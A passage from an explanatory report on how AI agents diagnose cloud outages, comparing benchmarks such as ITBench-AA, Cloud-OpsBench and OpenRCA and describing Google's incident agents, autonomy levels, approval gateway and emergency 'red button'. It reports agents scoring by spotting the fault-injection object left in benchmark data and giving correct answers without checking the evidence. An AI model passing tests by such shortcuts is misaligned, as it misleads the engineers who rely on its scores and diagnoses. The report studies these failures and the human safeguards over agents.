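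Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute the low scores of some slow models to over-investigation. A model that keeps searching finds more things that look wrong, such as components that failed at the same time or the tool that injected the fault, and adds them to its list. This explanation fits the scoring rule, but the evidence is a comparison between models that differ in many other ways. Gemini, for example, may have taken 83 turns because it was already struggling. Giving one model different turn limits would be a better test. Bi and colleagues' runs at higher reasoning settings come close to this. The longer searches in those runs slightly raised accuracy, but RCAtlas does not penalize extra names.

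By late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%, about nine points above the best score six months earlier. Step 5 Preview had 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 52.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns, 12.9 on average, but was not in the top three, so it scored at most 52.5%.

Models can score 56% in different ways, so the score is not necessarily the share of incidents diagnosed correctly. One model could give perfect answers for 56% of the incidents and miss a cause in the rest. Another could find every cause in 84% of the incidents but name, on average, one wrong object for every two right ones. An engineer would probably prefer the second model, since checking a wrongly named object is usually quicker than finding a missing cause.

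### When the test equipment is the answer

Some ITBench incidents were made with Chaos Mesh, a tool that breaks parts of a Kubernetes system on purpose. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, point out that the official cause in these incidents is the Chaos Mesh object that defines the fault, and that this object is in the data the agent reads. A real outage has no such object. ITBench-AA takes most of its incidents from IBM's public release, so the same problem probably affects part of its score. The use of Chaos Mesh can also lower a model's score, because naming the Chaos Mesh controller, the program that carries out the faults, counts as a wrong answer.

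Kuvshinova and Jin built an agent that searches a map of the Kubernetes objects, and tried to measure how much of its score came from real diagnosis. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses causes or adds wrong ones. The agent scored 0.95 on 19 incidents. When they removed hints about particular fault types from its instructions, its score fell to 0.70, barely above the 0.68 of an earlier version with hints. Without them, the agent still solved all five Chaos Mesh incidents in that set, where the answer was visible in the data.

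They then hid the Chaos Mesh objects and asked the agent for the first service the fault had affected. It found the service in 8 of 12 incidents. The figure is rough because it comes from a single run graded against labels they had written themselves, but the task is closer to what an engineer has to do.

A snapshot also avoids some of the problems agents face on live systems. In one incident, the shipping program had an invalid address for the service that calculates delivery prices. Kuvshinova and Jin's agent solved the incident from the snapshot but failed in two trials on a live system. In one trial, it looked up the right program, but the harness cut off the output before the line with the bad address. In the other, the connection to the trace store had silently stopped working. The agent then mistook a valid address for a faulty one and blamed checkout while the shipping program was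 still in its queue.

### What went wrong in 310 runs

Developers can't tell from a low score what to fix. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 310 recorded runs on ITBench incidents by an agent built with Codex, which used one of three models. The researchers classified the errors with MAST, a scheme developed at Berkeley from more than 1,600 runs of other agent systems. MAST has 14 types of error in three groups: faults in the agent's design, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop; misunderstandings between agents or between an agent and its environment, such as drifting off the task; and poor checking of the result.

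| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| True causes found, on average | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Types of error per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs that lost earlier parts of the conversation | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually failed for one or two identifiable reasons. It often found the right signals but accepted its conclusion without checking. GPT-OSS-120B's errors accumulated. In 94% of its runs, it described one step and then carried out another that was unrelated or redundant, and in long runs it could lose track of the alerts it had to explain. Kimi K2 strayed from the task in about a quarter of its failed runs, often because a command returned a small error and the model began debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the incident.

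Sebin and colleagues separated fatal errors from harmless ones by comparing how often each type appeared in successful and failed runs. Repeating a step was mostly harmless. It occurred in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, and checking the same metric again is often sensible. The errors they considered fatal included stopping too early, not recognising when the task was finished, losing the conversation history and straying from the task.

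They are inconsistent about poor checking. They call it the strongest predictor of failure, and it was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, but their closing list includes it among the errors an agent can recover from. Comparing failed and successful runs also can't show which errors caused a failure. For example, an agent that has already gone wrong may start to drift because it has nothing useful left to do.

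Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less often in its failed runs, which suggests that it sometimes stopped too soon. Looking for too long therefore may not explain every agent's failures, and a lower turn limit might help one model but hurt another.

In an earlier account of the same work, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) recommend that ordinary code, not the model, decide when a run is over. The code would wait for outside evidence, such as an alert clearing or a metric returning to normal. This makes sense for an agent that carries out repairs. An agent that only diagnoses can't clear an alert, so its developers would need another check, such as whether the proposed causes account for every alert.

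### Why the scores are so much higher on RCAtlas

On RCAtlas, GPT-6 Astra with Codex named a true cause first in 86.7% of cases, at least 34 points above its score on ITBench-AA. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things.

The difference in scoring alone could produce a gap this large. If every incident has one cause, an agent that ranks it first in 85% of incidents and always adds one wrong name has a PR@1 of 85%. Its precision at full recall is at most 42.5% if its list omits the cause in the other 15%. Incidents with several causes, which are rare on RCAtlas, widen the gap. An agent that independently has an 80% chance of finding each of two causes finds both only 64% of the time.

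Gemini 3 Flash's results on the 310 runs are consistent with this. It found 75.5% of the true causes on average, higher than any model's score on ITBench-AA, although newer models have since been tested on it. Sebin and colleagues measured recall, which gives partial credit for finding some of the causes and does not penalize naming wrong ones.

On ITBench-AA, agents also have to work out from the alerts when the failure happened, whereas RCAtlas gives them the period and a list of candidate causes. The cause on ITBench-AA can be any type of Kubernetes object, not only a service, pod or node. Screening for RCAtlas also removed cases without visible evidence.

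Five RCAtlas cases come from ITBench. Bi and colleagues report that the SQL agent got 84.4% of these right and Codex 80.0%, averaged over mid-tier models. So ITBench incidents are not all hard for current agents when the task is to name the service to look at first. These cases don't support a much broader conclusion, because each of the five counts for 20 percentage points and the cause in all of them is a service.

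Differences between the models explain less of the gap. The 47% from May is a poor comparison because the models tested at the launch of ITBench-AA were older than those on RCAtlas, but Astra's results show a large gap with the same model. However, Astra's harness and reasoning setting differed between the tests, and nobody has scored the same answers under both scoring rules.

Which score matters more depends on how the diagnosis is used. An engineer reading a list of suspects can start with the first and ignore a bad suggestion further down. If an agent repairs everything on its own list, each extra name may cause an unnecessary restart or rollback, and the outage continues if a cause is missing from the list.

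## A test of the evidence behind correct answers

RCAtlas and ITBench-AA grade only the names an agent submits. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether agents had collected the facts that would confirm their answers. The highest accuracy among eleven models was 78% on one application and 68% on another. But GPT-5 reached the correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second, nearly half of its correct diagnoses.

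### Replaying a failure

Cloud-OpsBench contains 754 failures of 57 types, ranging from exhausted memory quotas to code bugs. Wang and colleagues caused each failure on a real Kubernetes system running either OnlineBoutique, a demo shop with 11 services, or TrainTicket, a booking application with 41. They planned 800 failures and dropped 46 that didn't produce stable symptoms an agent could diagnose. For each of the rest, they ran twelve diagnostic tools on the broken system with all the relevant arguments and stored the output, about 600 responses per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,700 for TrainTicket.

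The agent starts with a description of the symptom and chooses its own queries, as it would on a live system, but the answers come from the stored responses. Every agent therefore investigates the same failure, whereas a fault injected twice into a live system may behave differently the second time. The agent also receives lists of the permitted component names and fault types, which makes guessing easier than in a real outage.

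The main measure is joint accuracy:

joint accuracy = (cases with both the component and the fault type right) ÷ (all cases)

This is stricter than naming the component alone. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but got both parts right in only 68%.

### What counts as complete evidence

For each case, annotators listed the facts that connect the symptom to its cause and, for each fact, every stored tool response that would establish it. Wang and colleagues call this an evidence graph. It has three facts on average and allows different routes to the same conclusion.

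In one case, OnlineBoutique's currency service stopped receiving calls. A Kubernetes service finds its pods with a selector, a list of labels that a pod must carry. Someone had set the selector to require "app=currencyservice" and "env=production", but the pods lacked the second label, so the service had nowhere to send calls. The evidence graph contains four facts:

- A: the service has no pods to send calls to.
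- B: its selector requires both labels.
- C: the pods lack "env=production".
- D: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the pods' labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent has established

A and (D or (B and C))

An agent that finds A and B but never looks at the pods' labels has incomplete evidence, even if it correctly reports a selector mismatch. The evidence closure rate is the share of cases in which the agent's tool results satisfy the whole formula, and extra queries don't lower it.

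Closure depends only on what the tools returned, so an agent can achieve it and still misunderstand the evidence. Qwen3-14B, a small model, had complete evidence but gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.

| Model | OnlineBoutique: accuracy | OnlineBoutique: closure | TrainTicket: accuracy | TrainTicket: closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
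| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

The eleven models averaged 59% accuracy on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GPT-5 stopped early, averaging fewer than six steps on OnlineBoutique. Long investigations could also be incomplete. Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps, but it repeated an earlier query in 45% of its tool calls and reached closure in only 19% of cases.

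An agent might also have confirmed its answer in a way the annotators hadn't thought of. To check this, Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen runs from three of the models in which the answer was correct but the evidence was incomplete. In 73% of them, the agent had found a revealing error message and stopped without inspecting the faulty setting or component. In 22%, it had guessed while other explanations were still possible. Only 5% had reached the answer by a valid route missing from the graph.

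Most of these answers were therefore partly supported rather than pure guesses, since the error message often pointed strongly to the right cause. If the 22% holds for GPT-5, pure guesses account for about 7% of its OnlineBoutique cases.

### When a repair follows

Missing evidence matters more when someone acts on the answer. In another OnlineBoutique case, the shipping service had no pods to send calls to because its selector was "app=shipping_service", while the pods were labeled "app=shippingservice", without the underscore. The agent correctly reported a selector mismatch but never looked up the pods' labels. To repair the service, it would have had to guess the spelling, and the outage would have continued if it guessed wrong.

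If the selector had been right and someone had accidentally reduced the number of shipping pods to zero, the service would also have had no pods to send calls to. An agent that assumed a mismatch and removed the underscore would have added a second fault. When an engineer restarted the pods, they would have carried the old label, and the service still wouldn't have found them. A single query to look up the pods would have distinguished the two situations.

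A correct diagnosis can also rest on a symptom that several faults share. In a third case, response times in the product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly blamed a delay in the program's code without looking at the code. A slow network could have caused the same rise. An agent that always blamed the code would pass every test case where the code was at fault, but in production it would sometimes roll back a healthy release and leave the network problem unfixed.

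### Misread data and unfinished searches

OpenRCA is an earlier collection of 335 failures from three companies' systems. Agents have to diagnose the failures from raw telemetry, and their investigations often go wrong. An agent gets credit only if it correctly names the faulty component, the time and the reason. The best score on the leaderboard of Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) was 11.3% in January 2025.

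Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all 335 failures, using RCA-Agent, the design in which a controller plans without seeing the data. They then used Claude Code to classify the errors in the 1,675 runs and checked its classifications by hand. The commonest errors were:

| Error | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
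| Reading a meaning into the data that the values did not support | 71.2% |
| Leaving out relevant components or metrics | 63.9% |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Writing analysis code that failed | 27.2% |
| Relying on only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |

The first two errors occurred in more than half of every model's runs. The rate of failed code varied much more between models, from 1.8% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Although Gemini's code rarely failed, it still misread data, the most common error, in 66.9% of its runs.

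Kim and colleagues' comparison of five models can't establish their conclusion that RCA-Agent's architecture is the main problem, because the models might share the same weaknesses. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Beyond Fault Localization*. They ran nine agent designs with the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, on 500 train-ticket failures. RCA-Agent named a root cause in 46.6% of cases, while three general-purpose agents that could keep adapting their searches did so in 78–80%.

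Models can reason badly even when they don't have to handle large amounts of data. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this work by converting the telemetry into alerts beforehand, giving six open models a map of the system and a few simple tools, and not asking them to write code. Across 48,000 runs, the study still identified 16 types of reasoning failure, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Companies can nevertheless prevent some errors by preparing data well. For example, Kim and colleagues traced many timing errors to time zones.

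### Getting the path wrong

An agent may name the right component and still be wrong about how its failure reached the users. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenRCA 2.0* with 500 new failures in three applications. They injected the faults themselves, so they could trace the effects forward from the known cause. Across eleven models, agents named at least one true cause in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. The agents found the exact set of causes in 20.7%.

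Lu and colleagues measured the same problem in more detail. After each run, the agent had to draw the links along which the failure had spread. They compared this drawing with one that annotators had checked:

link score = 2 × (correct links drawn) ÷ (links drawn + true links)

Suppose a database failure spreads to orders, then to checkout, then to the frontend, which makes three links. An agent correctly blames the database but draws only two links, one from the database straight to the frontend and one from checkout to the frontend. Only the link from checkout is correct, so the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4.

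Even among runs that named the right cause, no agent averaged more than 0.67. An engineer who relies on the agent's explanation to decide which services to restart or which customers to warn could be misled even when the agent names the right cause.

In successful investigations, agents usually stayed with the affected services and used what they found to choose the next query. In failed ones, they moved to unrelated services or repeated shallow searches, and often took more steps. This agrees with the 310 ITBench runs, where researchers considered straying from the task a fatal error.

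### What a stronger model fixes

Lu and colleagues also ran ThinkDepth.ai, an open-source research agent, with two models. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, and the gain was largest when the failure had passed through many services. But the switch also raised the cost per case from $0.21 to $4.64. The link score for correct answers barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.67.

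They coded the errors in every failed run. One run can contain several.

| Error in failed runs | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not test a claimed link between services | 71 (68%) | 27 (54%) |
| Did not check the resources of a specific component | 66 (63%) | 17 (34%) |
| Misread telemetry, for example confusing caller and callee | 64 (62%) | 43 (86%) |
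| Did not compare with data from before the incident | 54 (52%) | 13 (26%) |
| Gave a cause outside the permitted categories | 21 (20%) | 41 (82%) |

Misread telemetry accounts for a larger share of Sonnet's failures than Qwen's, but Sonnet failed less often, so it misread telemetry in fewer failed runs overall. Sonnet improved on Qwen mostly by checking evidence that Qwen didn't check. It checked the resources of a named component, such as its memory, in 83% of its runs, compared with 17% for Qwen. Only the last error in the table was more common for Sonnet in absolute terms.

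Newer models have kept getting better at finding the right answer. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%, three times the best score of January 2025, although part of that gain may come from a better harness. On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, a test by a company that sells monitoring software, GPT-6 Astra found the right answer in all 108 trials. Twelve of the scenarios included clues that made a harmless change look like the cause. Cloud-OpsBench tested older models than Astra, so its closure rates may understate how thoroughly current models investigate.

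### What a better harness fixes

A different harness can make the same model investigate much more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Codex and in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with a limit of 50 diagnostic calls in each. On TrainTicket, Codex raised accuracy from 55% to 67% and closure from 38% to 81%, while using about 60% more tokens. Since closure exceeded accuracy by 14 points, Codex must have had complete evidence and still given the wrong answer in at least 14% of cases.

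Changing the instructions also had limited effect. Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to form a hypothesis about every category of metric and, in a separate experiment, warned it about common errors. Forming hypotheses led it to examine more data, but neither change meaningfully improved its diagnoses, and it continued to misread what it found. Letting RCA-Agent's controller see the code and full output reduced communication errors, by about 15 percentage points for one model, but the number of fully correct answers rose only slightly, for example from one to three out of 41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

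Lu and colleagues had more success with DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools based on the errors they had catalogued. DiagGuard summarises the available data before the first query, gives the agent a checklist, and makes the agent compare its draft answer with the evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and test collection. Some of these gains are small, since 3.5 points meant two cases out of 57. The strongest evidence comes from five repeated runs on 400 incidents, where average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

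DiagGuard also reduced skipped checks. The share of runs that failed to test a claimed link fell from 57% to 45%, and the rate of giving up on a data source after an error or empty result fell from 15% to 5%. The rate of misread telemetry did not fall significantly (11.8% before and 13.6% after). As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, getting agents to examine more evidence was easier than getting them to interpret it correctly.

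A harness can also handle part of the reasoning. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the model examines one component at a time and labels it a cause or a symptom, while ordinary code decides where to look next and combines the labels. This design was more accurate and consistent on ITBench tasks than a loop in which the model chose its own steps, so some fixed steps can help even though general-purpose agents have succeeded elsewhere.

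Wang and colleagues gave three models successful past investigations of similar symptoms, which helped on one application but not reliably on the other. On OnlineBoutique, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% and closure from 62% to 75%. On TrainTicket, closure rose from 40% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 56%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an old investigation may lead the agent to skip a check that the new incident needs.

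### What an engineer can check in a report

If the harness records tool calls, an engineer can confirm that a quoted log line exists, rerun the query and compare the figures. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) grades agents in a similar way. Nearly all of its 661 checkpoints set a numeric condition, so an agent can't pass them just by mentioning the right metric. The engineer can also check whether the agent compared the incident with normal operation and inspected whatever it proposes to change. If the agent diagnoses a selector mismatch, the record should include both the selector and the pods' labels.

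Genuine output can still be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port. The connection failed, and the agents could cite that failure as evidence of a fault. An engineer who only checked that the agents hadn't invented the result would miss the mistake. The engineer also needs to check the query, including its time period and the name of the component.

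Evidence the agent never looked at is harder to notice. An agent may list five pieces of supporting evidence without running the one query whose result would have contradicted them. The record shows which queries the agent ran, but the engineer has to know which others were needed. The engineer also can't calculate evidence closure during a real incident, because the annotators built their graphs from causes they already knew.

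The written explanation is also limited as evidence, because it may describe a path the agent never tested and may not show what led the model to its answer.

An agent can reduce this burden by saying when it doesn't know. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes a production system for diagnosing datacentre networks that withholds a diagnosis when the evidence is ambiguous. Cloud-OpsBench's accuracy measure counts a missing answer as wrong, so a model chosen for its accuracy score may be one that guesses when an engineer would prefer to be told that two explanations remain.

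## Google's incident-response agents in production

The benchmarks test whether an agent can diagnose a staged or recorded failure, but Google's agents work on its live systems, where they also propose changes and, for some minor incidents, make them without human approval. Google's fullest account of them is *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering), a May 2026 white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. Google reports that some of these tools help its engineers end outages faster, but it has not published how often its agents' changes are wrong.

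### One alert, from first query to repair

Suppose the hypothetical shop with the faulty version 42 of checkout ran on Google's systems. When the alert fires, a read-only system called AI Alert receives it before the on-call engineer does and has about two minutes to add information. Several agents work in parallel to query the monitoring data, the logs, the records of recent changes and the map of which services depend on which. They attach their findings to the alert, with links to the source data. In this case, they would note that version 42 went to servers 07 and 12 at 14:02 and that nearly all the failures come from those two servers.

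In the July 2025 Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria, a software engineer who builds incident-response agents, said that people responding to an incident typically take three or four minutes to get to their desk. By then an agent may have found the cause, or at least ruled out the common ones.

Another tool, Incident Hypothesis, suggests a single likely cause and ways to check it. It draws on logs, unusual metrics, written procedures and similar past incidents. For the shop, it might identify version 42 as the likely cause and suggest comparing its error rate with version 41's. The engineer can also open an investigation dashboard, a page of evidence assembled automatically for that incident. Product teams at Google have written more than a hundred small diagnostic programs for their own services, and the dashboard runs the relevant ones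 in parallel.

AI Operator is the agent that can move from diagnosis to repair. It follows several lines of investigation at once, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents, and can start sub-agents to examine one part of the system more closely. Engineers can read its reasoning while it works and redirect it. Once it settles on a cause, it selects a mitigation, which in the shop example would be to return servers 07 and 12 to version 41. If it can't find the cause or the situation is outside its set limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with a summary of what it has tried.

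AI Operator can get the rollback carried out only by sending a request to Actus, a separate gateway that gives agents a list of permitted mitigations and turns each request into an exact plan. Actus tests the plan without executing it, confirms that it concerns an open incident, and checks whether other changes are under way. Depending on the risk, it executes the plan or asks an engineer for approval. After execution, it checks whether the change went through. AI Operator waits for a set period, and if the alert has not cleared, it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation.

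### Five levels of autonomy

Google describes how independently its agents work on a scale from L0 to L4. The levels differ in which tasks people still do:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the change | Carries it out | Manages several steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
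| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Roughly, an L1 agent can only read, an L2 agent proposes changes, and an L3 agent executes them, though it often still notifies an engineer. An L4 agent could also handle incidents that no written procedure covers, by trying mitigations one at a time and undoing any that made things worse.

Moving from L0 to L1 mostly requires building the tools and getting engineers to use them. For L2, Google needs a safe way to execute changes and confidence that the agent proposes the right ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider the step to L3 critical, because at that level nobody reviews a change before the agent makes it. To reach L3, an agent has to show a sustained and statistically significant success rate on incidents whose answers experts have verified, and it is promoted only for specific,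 well-bounded situations. The same agent could therefore be at L3 for restarting a stuck program and at L2 for moving traffic between regions. To reach L4, it would have to manage complex incidents from start to finish.

Google has not said what success rate it requires for L3, but a strict standard would take a lot of evidence. If an agent's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes n changes in a row without an error is

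(1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator needs to see 299 changes without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05). Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If a type of incident occurs 20 times a year, showing a rate below 1% would take 15 years. This favours automating common, repetitive faults, and Google intends to start with ones such as local capacity shortages and known temporary failures.

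According to the white paper, AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. That would be a recent change, because Llamas said in July 2025 that all the agents he had seen needed human approval before they acted. The white paper's claim also fits poorly with *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, a 2026 interview with the head of Google's reliability engineers. Zelesko encouraged broad use of agents for investigation, but said that for mitigation "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point". The interview may predate the white paper by some weeks, or Zelesko may have left out a small number of exceptions. In either case, his comments suggest that changes without approval are still a small part of what Google's agents do.

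### Grading against what engineers did

To judge whether an agent chose the right mitigation, Google has to know what ended the incident. Until recently, it usually had no record of this. Haria estimated that in 99% of incidents, his team didn't know how the on-call engineer had fixed the problem. Logs and dashboards often disappeared after 20 or 30 days, so the team couldn't test a new agent on old incidents. The word "escalate" also caused confusion. The team used it to mean passing a problem to another service's engineers, but it had a different meaning in Google's incident software, and some people took it as advice to raise the incident's severity.

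Google now collects the answers as part of normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which action mitigated it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. A program called IRM-Analyzer also uses people's chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct the steps they took. Google sorts the answers into three grades. Human experts have verified the Gold answers. Programs generate the Silver answers, and Google measures their reliability against the Gold ones. The Bronze answers come from simple automatic rules.

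Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. The proposed mitigation has to match the verified one exactly, so "roll back" gets no credit unless the agent names the right program and version. A language model separately grades the agent's investigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one failed case in which this model critiqued AI Operator's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

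The final scores are precision and recall, which in this setting come to:

precision = correct mitigations ÷ mitigations proposed

recall = correct mitigations ÷ all incidents tested

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 incidents, proposes a mitigation in 400 and hands the other 600 to engineers. If 360 of its proposals are correct, its precision is 90% and its recall 36%. For an agent that acts without approval, precision matters more than recall, because a wrong change can do harm, while a handover only takes some time.

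Mistakes in the reference answers distort these scores. If the automatic rules behind the Bronze answers are wrong in 10% of incidents, an agent that is always right will appear to have 90% precision. To correct for this, Google has experts check a sample chosen to include many kinds of incident. Gold answers can also be wrong, because a tired engineer may accept the suggested mitigation without much thought, and a service sometimes recovers by itself just after somebody restarts it, which makes the restart look like the fix.

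### What each safeguard is meant to stop

An agent that used its developer's account would always have all of the developer's permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a single mistaken prompt could then bring down Google's infrastructure worldwide. They apply least privilege by giving each agent its own identity and granting access only when a task requires it. Separate identities also let Google reserve some actions for people and trace every change to the agent that made it.

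Every tool that agents use must offer a dry run, which calculates what a change would do without making it. Dry runs are meant to catch changes with unexpected consequences. Suppose a service runs in five groups of servers, which Google calls cells, and each is at 70% of its capacity. An agent plans to drain one cell by sending its traffic to the others. The dry run shows that the remaining four would rise to 87.5%, so the change looks safe.

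If two agents ask to drain different cells at the same moment, each dry run shows the remaining four cells at 87.5% of capacity. Draining both would push the remaining three to 117% and overload them, so Actus checks for other actions in progress. The tools must also have their own limits, such as a check on spare capacity and a cap on simultaneous changes, and these apply to people as well as agents.

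Agents can also get stuck in a loop. Restarting a program might briefly cause errors that set off an alert, which leads the agent to restart it again. Google limits how often an agent may act and uses automatic cut-offs, called circuit breakers, to stop one that is out of control.

Draining a cell may be harmless at night but dangerous when traffic in the region peaks, so Google's software assesses the risk before each action. It checks the time of day, releases and incidents in progress, and how much of its permitted downtime the service has used. If the risk is high or production is behaving strangely, Actus changes an L3 request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. In a large outage, engineers could receive many of these requests at once, when they have the least time to consider each one.

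In an emergency, engineers can use a "red button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from every agent. The button doesn't undo changes that agents have already made, so engineers would still have to find those in the records and decide which to reverse.

Theofilos Papapanagiotou, an engineer at Amazon, proposes similar rules in *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*. Agents would be read-only by default, and any change would require a dry run, a reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation.

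A change can pass all these checks and still not fix the problem. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated incident in which an engineer works with an agent at the command line. The agent recommended restarting the failing program, and the engineer approved the plan because it looked sound, but the restart failed. The agent then found that other programs in the same cell were healthy, which suggested a fault in this program or its settings. The engineer told it which source code folder to examine, and in under two minutes it found an error in a recent configuration change. The engineer's approval had not caught the agent's mistake, though the failed restart only caused a delay.

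Google also expects rollbacks to become riskier. It is preparing for AI to quadruple the number of code changes its developers make. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last working version, rolling back to it may remove security fixes along with the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues would rather switch off only the faulty feature or have an agent quickly write a fix.

### Measured effects

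Google's main measure is the mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop the harm to users.

| Tool | Reported result | How Google measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident Hypothesis | 10% less time to mitigate | A/B test |
| Investigation dashboards | About 44% less time on supported incidents | Not described |
| AI Operator | Thousands of incidents handled | Count only |

The 10% figure is the best supported because it comes from an A/B test. In such a test, one group gets the tool and a comparable group doesn't, so a difference between them is probably due to the tool. Zhao and colleagues ask for this kind of controlled trial in production, but few companies have enough incidents to run one. Google doesn't state how many incidents the test covered, how uncertain the result is, or how long mitigation took without the tool. If mitigation averaged an hour, the suggestions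 saved six minutes. A few very long outages can also heavily affect averages of this kind.

The dashboards' 44% saving may partly reflect which incidents they support. Teams are likely to write diagnostic programs for faults they already understand, which engineers would probably fix faster anyway. The saving across all incidents must also be smaller. If the dashboards supported 30% of incidents, and those would otherwise have taken as long on average as the rest, the overall saving would be about 13%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report that automatic anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%, but not how many of the extra findings were useful.

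Both percentages measure how much the software helps people who then decide what to do. There is no comparable figure for AI Operator. The white paper says it has "successfully run" on thousands of incidents. This can't mean it solved them all, because the paper shows one it got wrong. Those thousands may be a small share of Google's total, since Haria spoke loosely of 1,000 incidents a day, or 365,000 a year.

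Google has not published how often the changes AI Operator made without approval were wrong, how often they made an incident worse, or how many incidents it handed to engineers. Google's nightly tests and stored records should allow it to calculate most of these figures. No outside group has evaluated the system. Google sells Gemini and the platform on which it builds these agents, so it has a reason to present them favourably.

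Even good results might not carry over to other companies. Zelesko described a five-year effort to move Google's teams onto the same systems for releases, monitoring, capacity and incident response, so an agent that learns one set of tools can work across many products. Malesevic and Heiser, in a blog post also called *AI in SRE*, write that Google relies heavily on versions of Gemini trained further on its internal data. Llamas said that most of the work in building the agents was connecting tools and data, which had nothing to do with AI. For example, some of Google's tools reported times in different time zones, which confused the agent until the team set them all to headquarters time. A company with older and less uniform systems would have more of this work to do, and too few incidents to measure whether it had helped.

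Malesevic and Heiser also advise against replacing automation that already works. If a script reliably restarts a failed program, a language model would add cost and unpredictability for no benefit.

### Whether engineers can still step in

All these arrangements assume that engineers can take over when an agent fails. Engineers learn to do this largely by handling incidents, and agents leave them fewer to handle. Haria didn't want agents to resolve outages without engineers hearing about them, because engineers design better systems after experiencing failures. The podcast's host mentioned *Ironies of Automation*, a well-known paper on how people get worse at a task as they automate it and are then in trouble when the automation fails.

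Papapanagiotou and colleagues take a different position in the white paper, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when those skills can't keep up with the amount of work. They argue that engineers should instead design the limits on agents, verify the data used to grade them and supervise their behavior. When an interviewer asked how engineers would keep their skills sharp, Zelesko said they still need to understand the infrastructure, though perhaps at a more general level than today, and that AI can help by teaching them how systems fit together. Zelesko also expects engineers to be on call much less often.

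There is a good case for relying less on manual skill. Engineers have given up many manual skills as software improved, and the people who design a safeguard may understand the system better than someone who has restarted it a hundred times. But Google still depends on manual skill in some situations. AI Operator passes on the incidents it can't solve, which will tend to be unusual. If it handles 80% of a team's incidents, the engineers get a fifth of their former practice, and their remaining cases are harder on average. Pressing the red button in a major outage could also return routine work to people who have not done it for months.

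Malesevic and Heiser require every agent to have an automated or manual backup, and want plans for keeping the business running if the AI fails. A manual backup works only if somebody can still do the job. AI can explain how the parts of a system fit together, but this doesn't give engineers practice at diagnosing failures under time pressure. Companies could test engineers' skills with drills in which they handle an incident without agents, and compare how long the drills take from year to year. Google has not published such a comparison.

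Human judgment may also be needed for longer than the autonomy scale suggests. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs and traces but says it still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence.

### IBM's tool for support engineers

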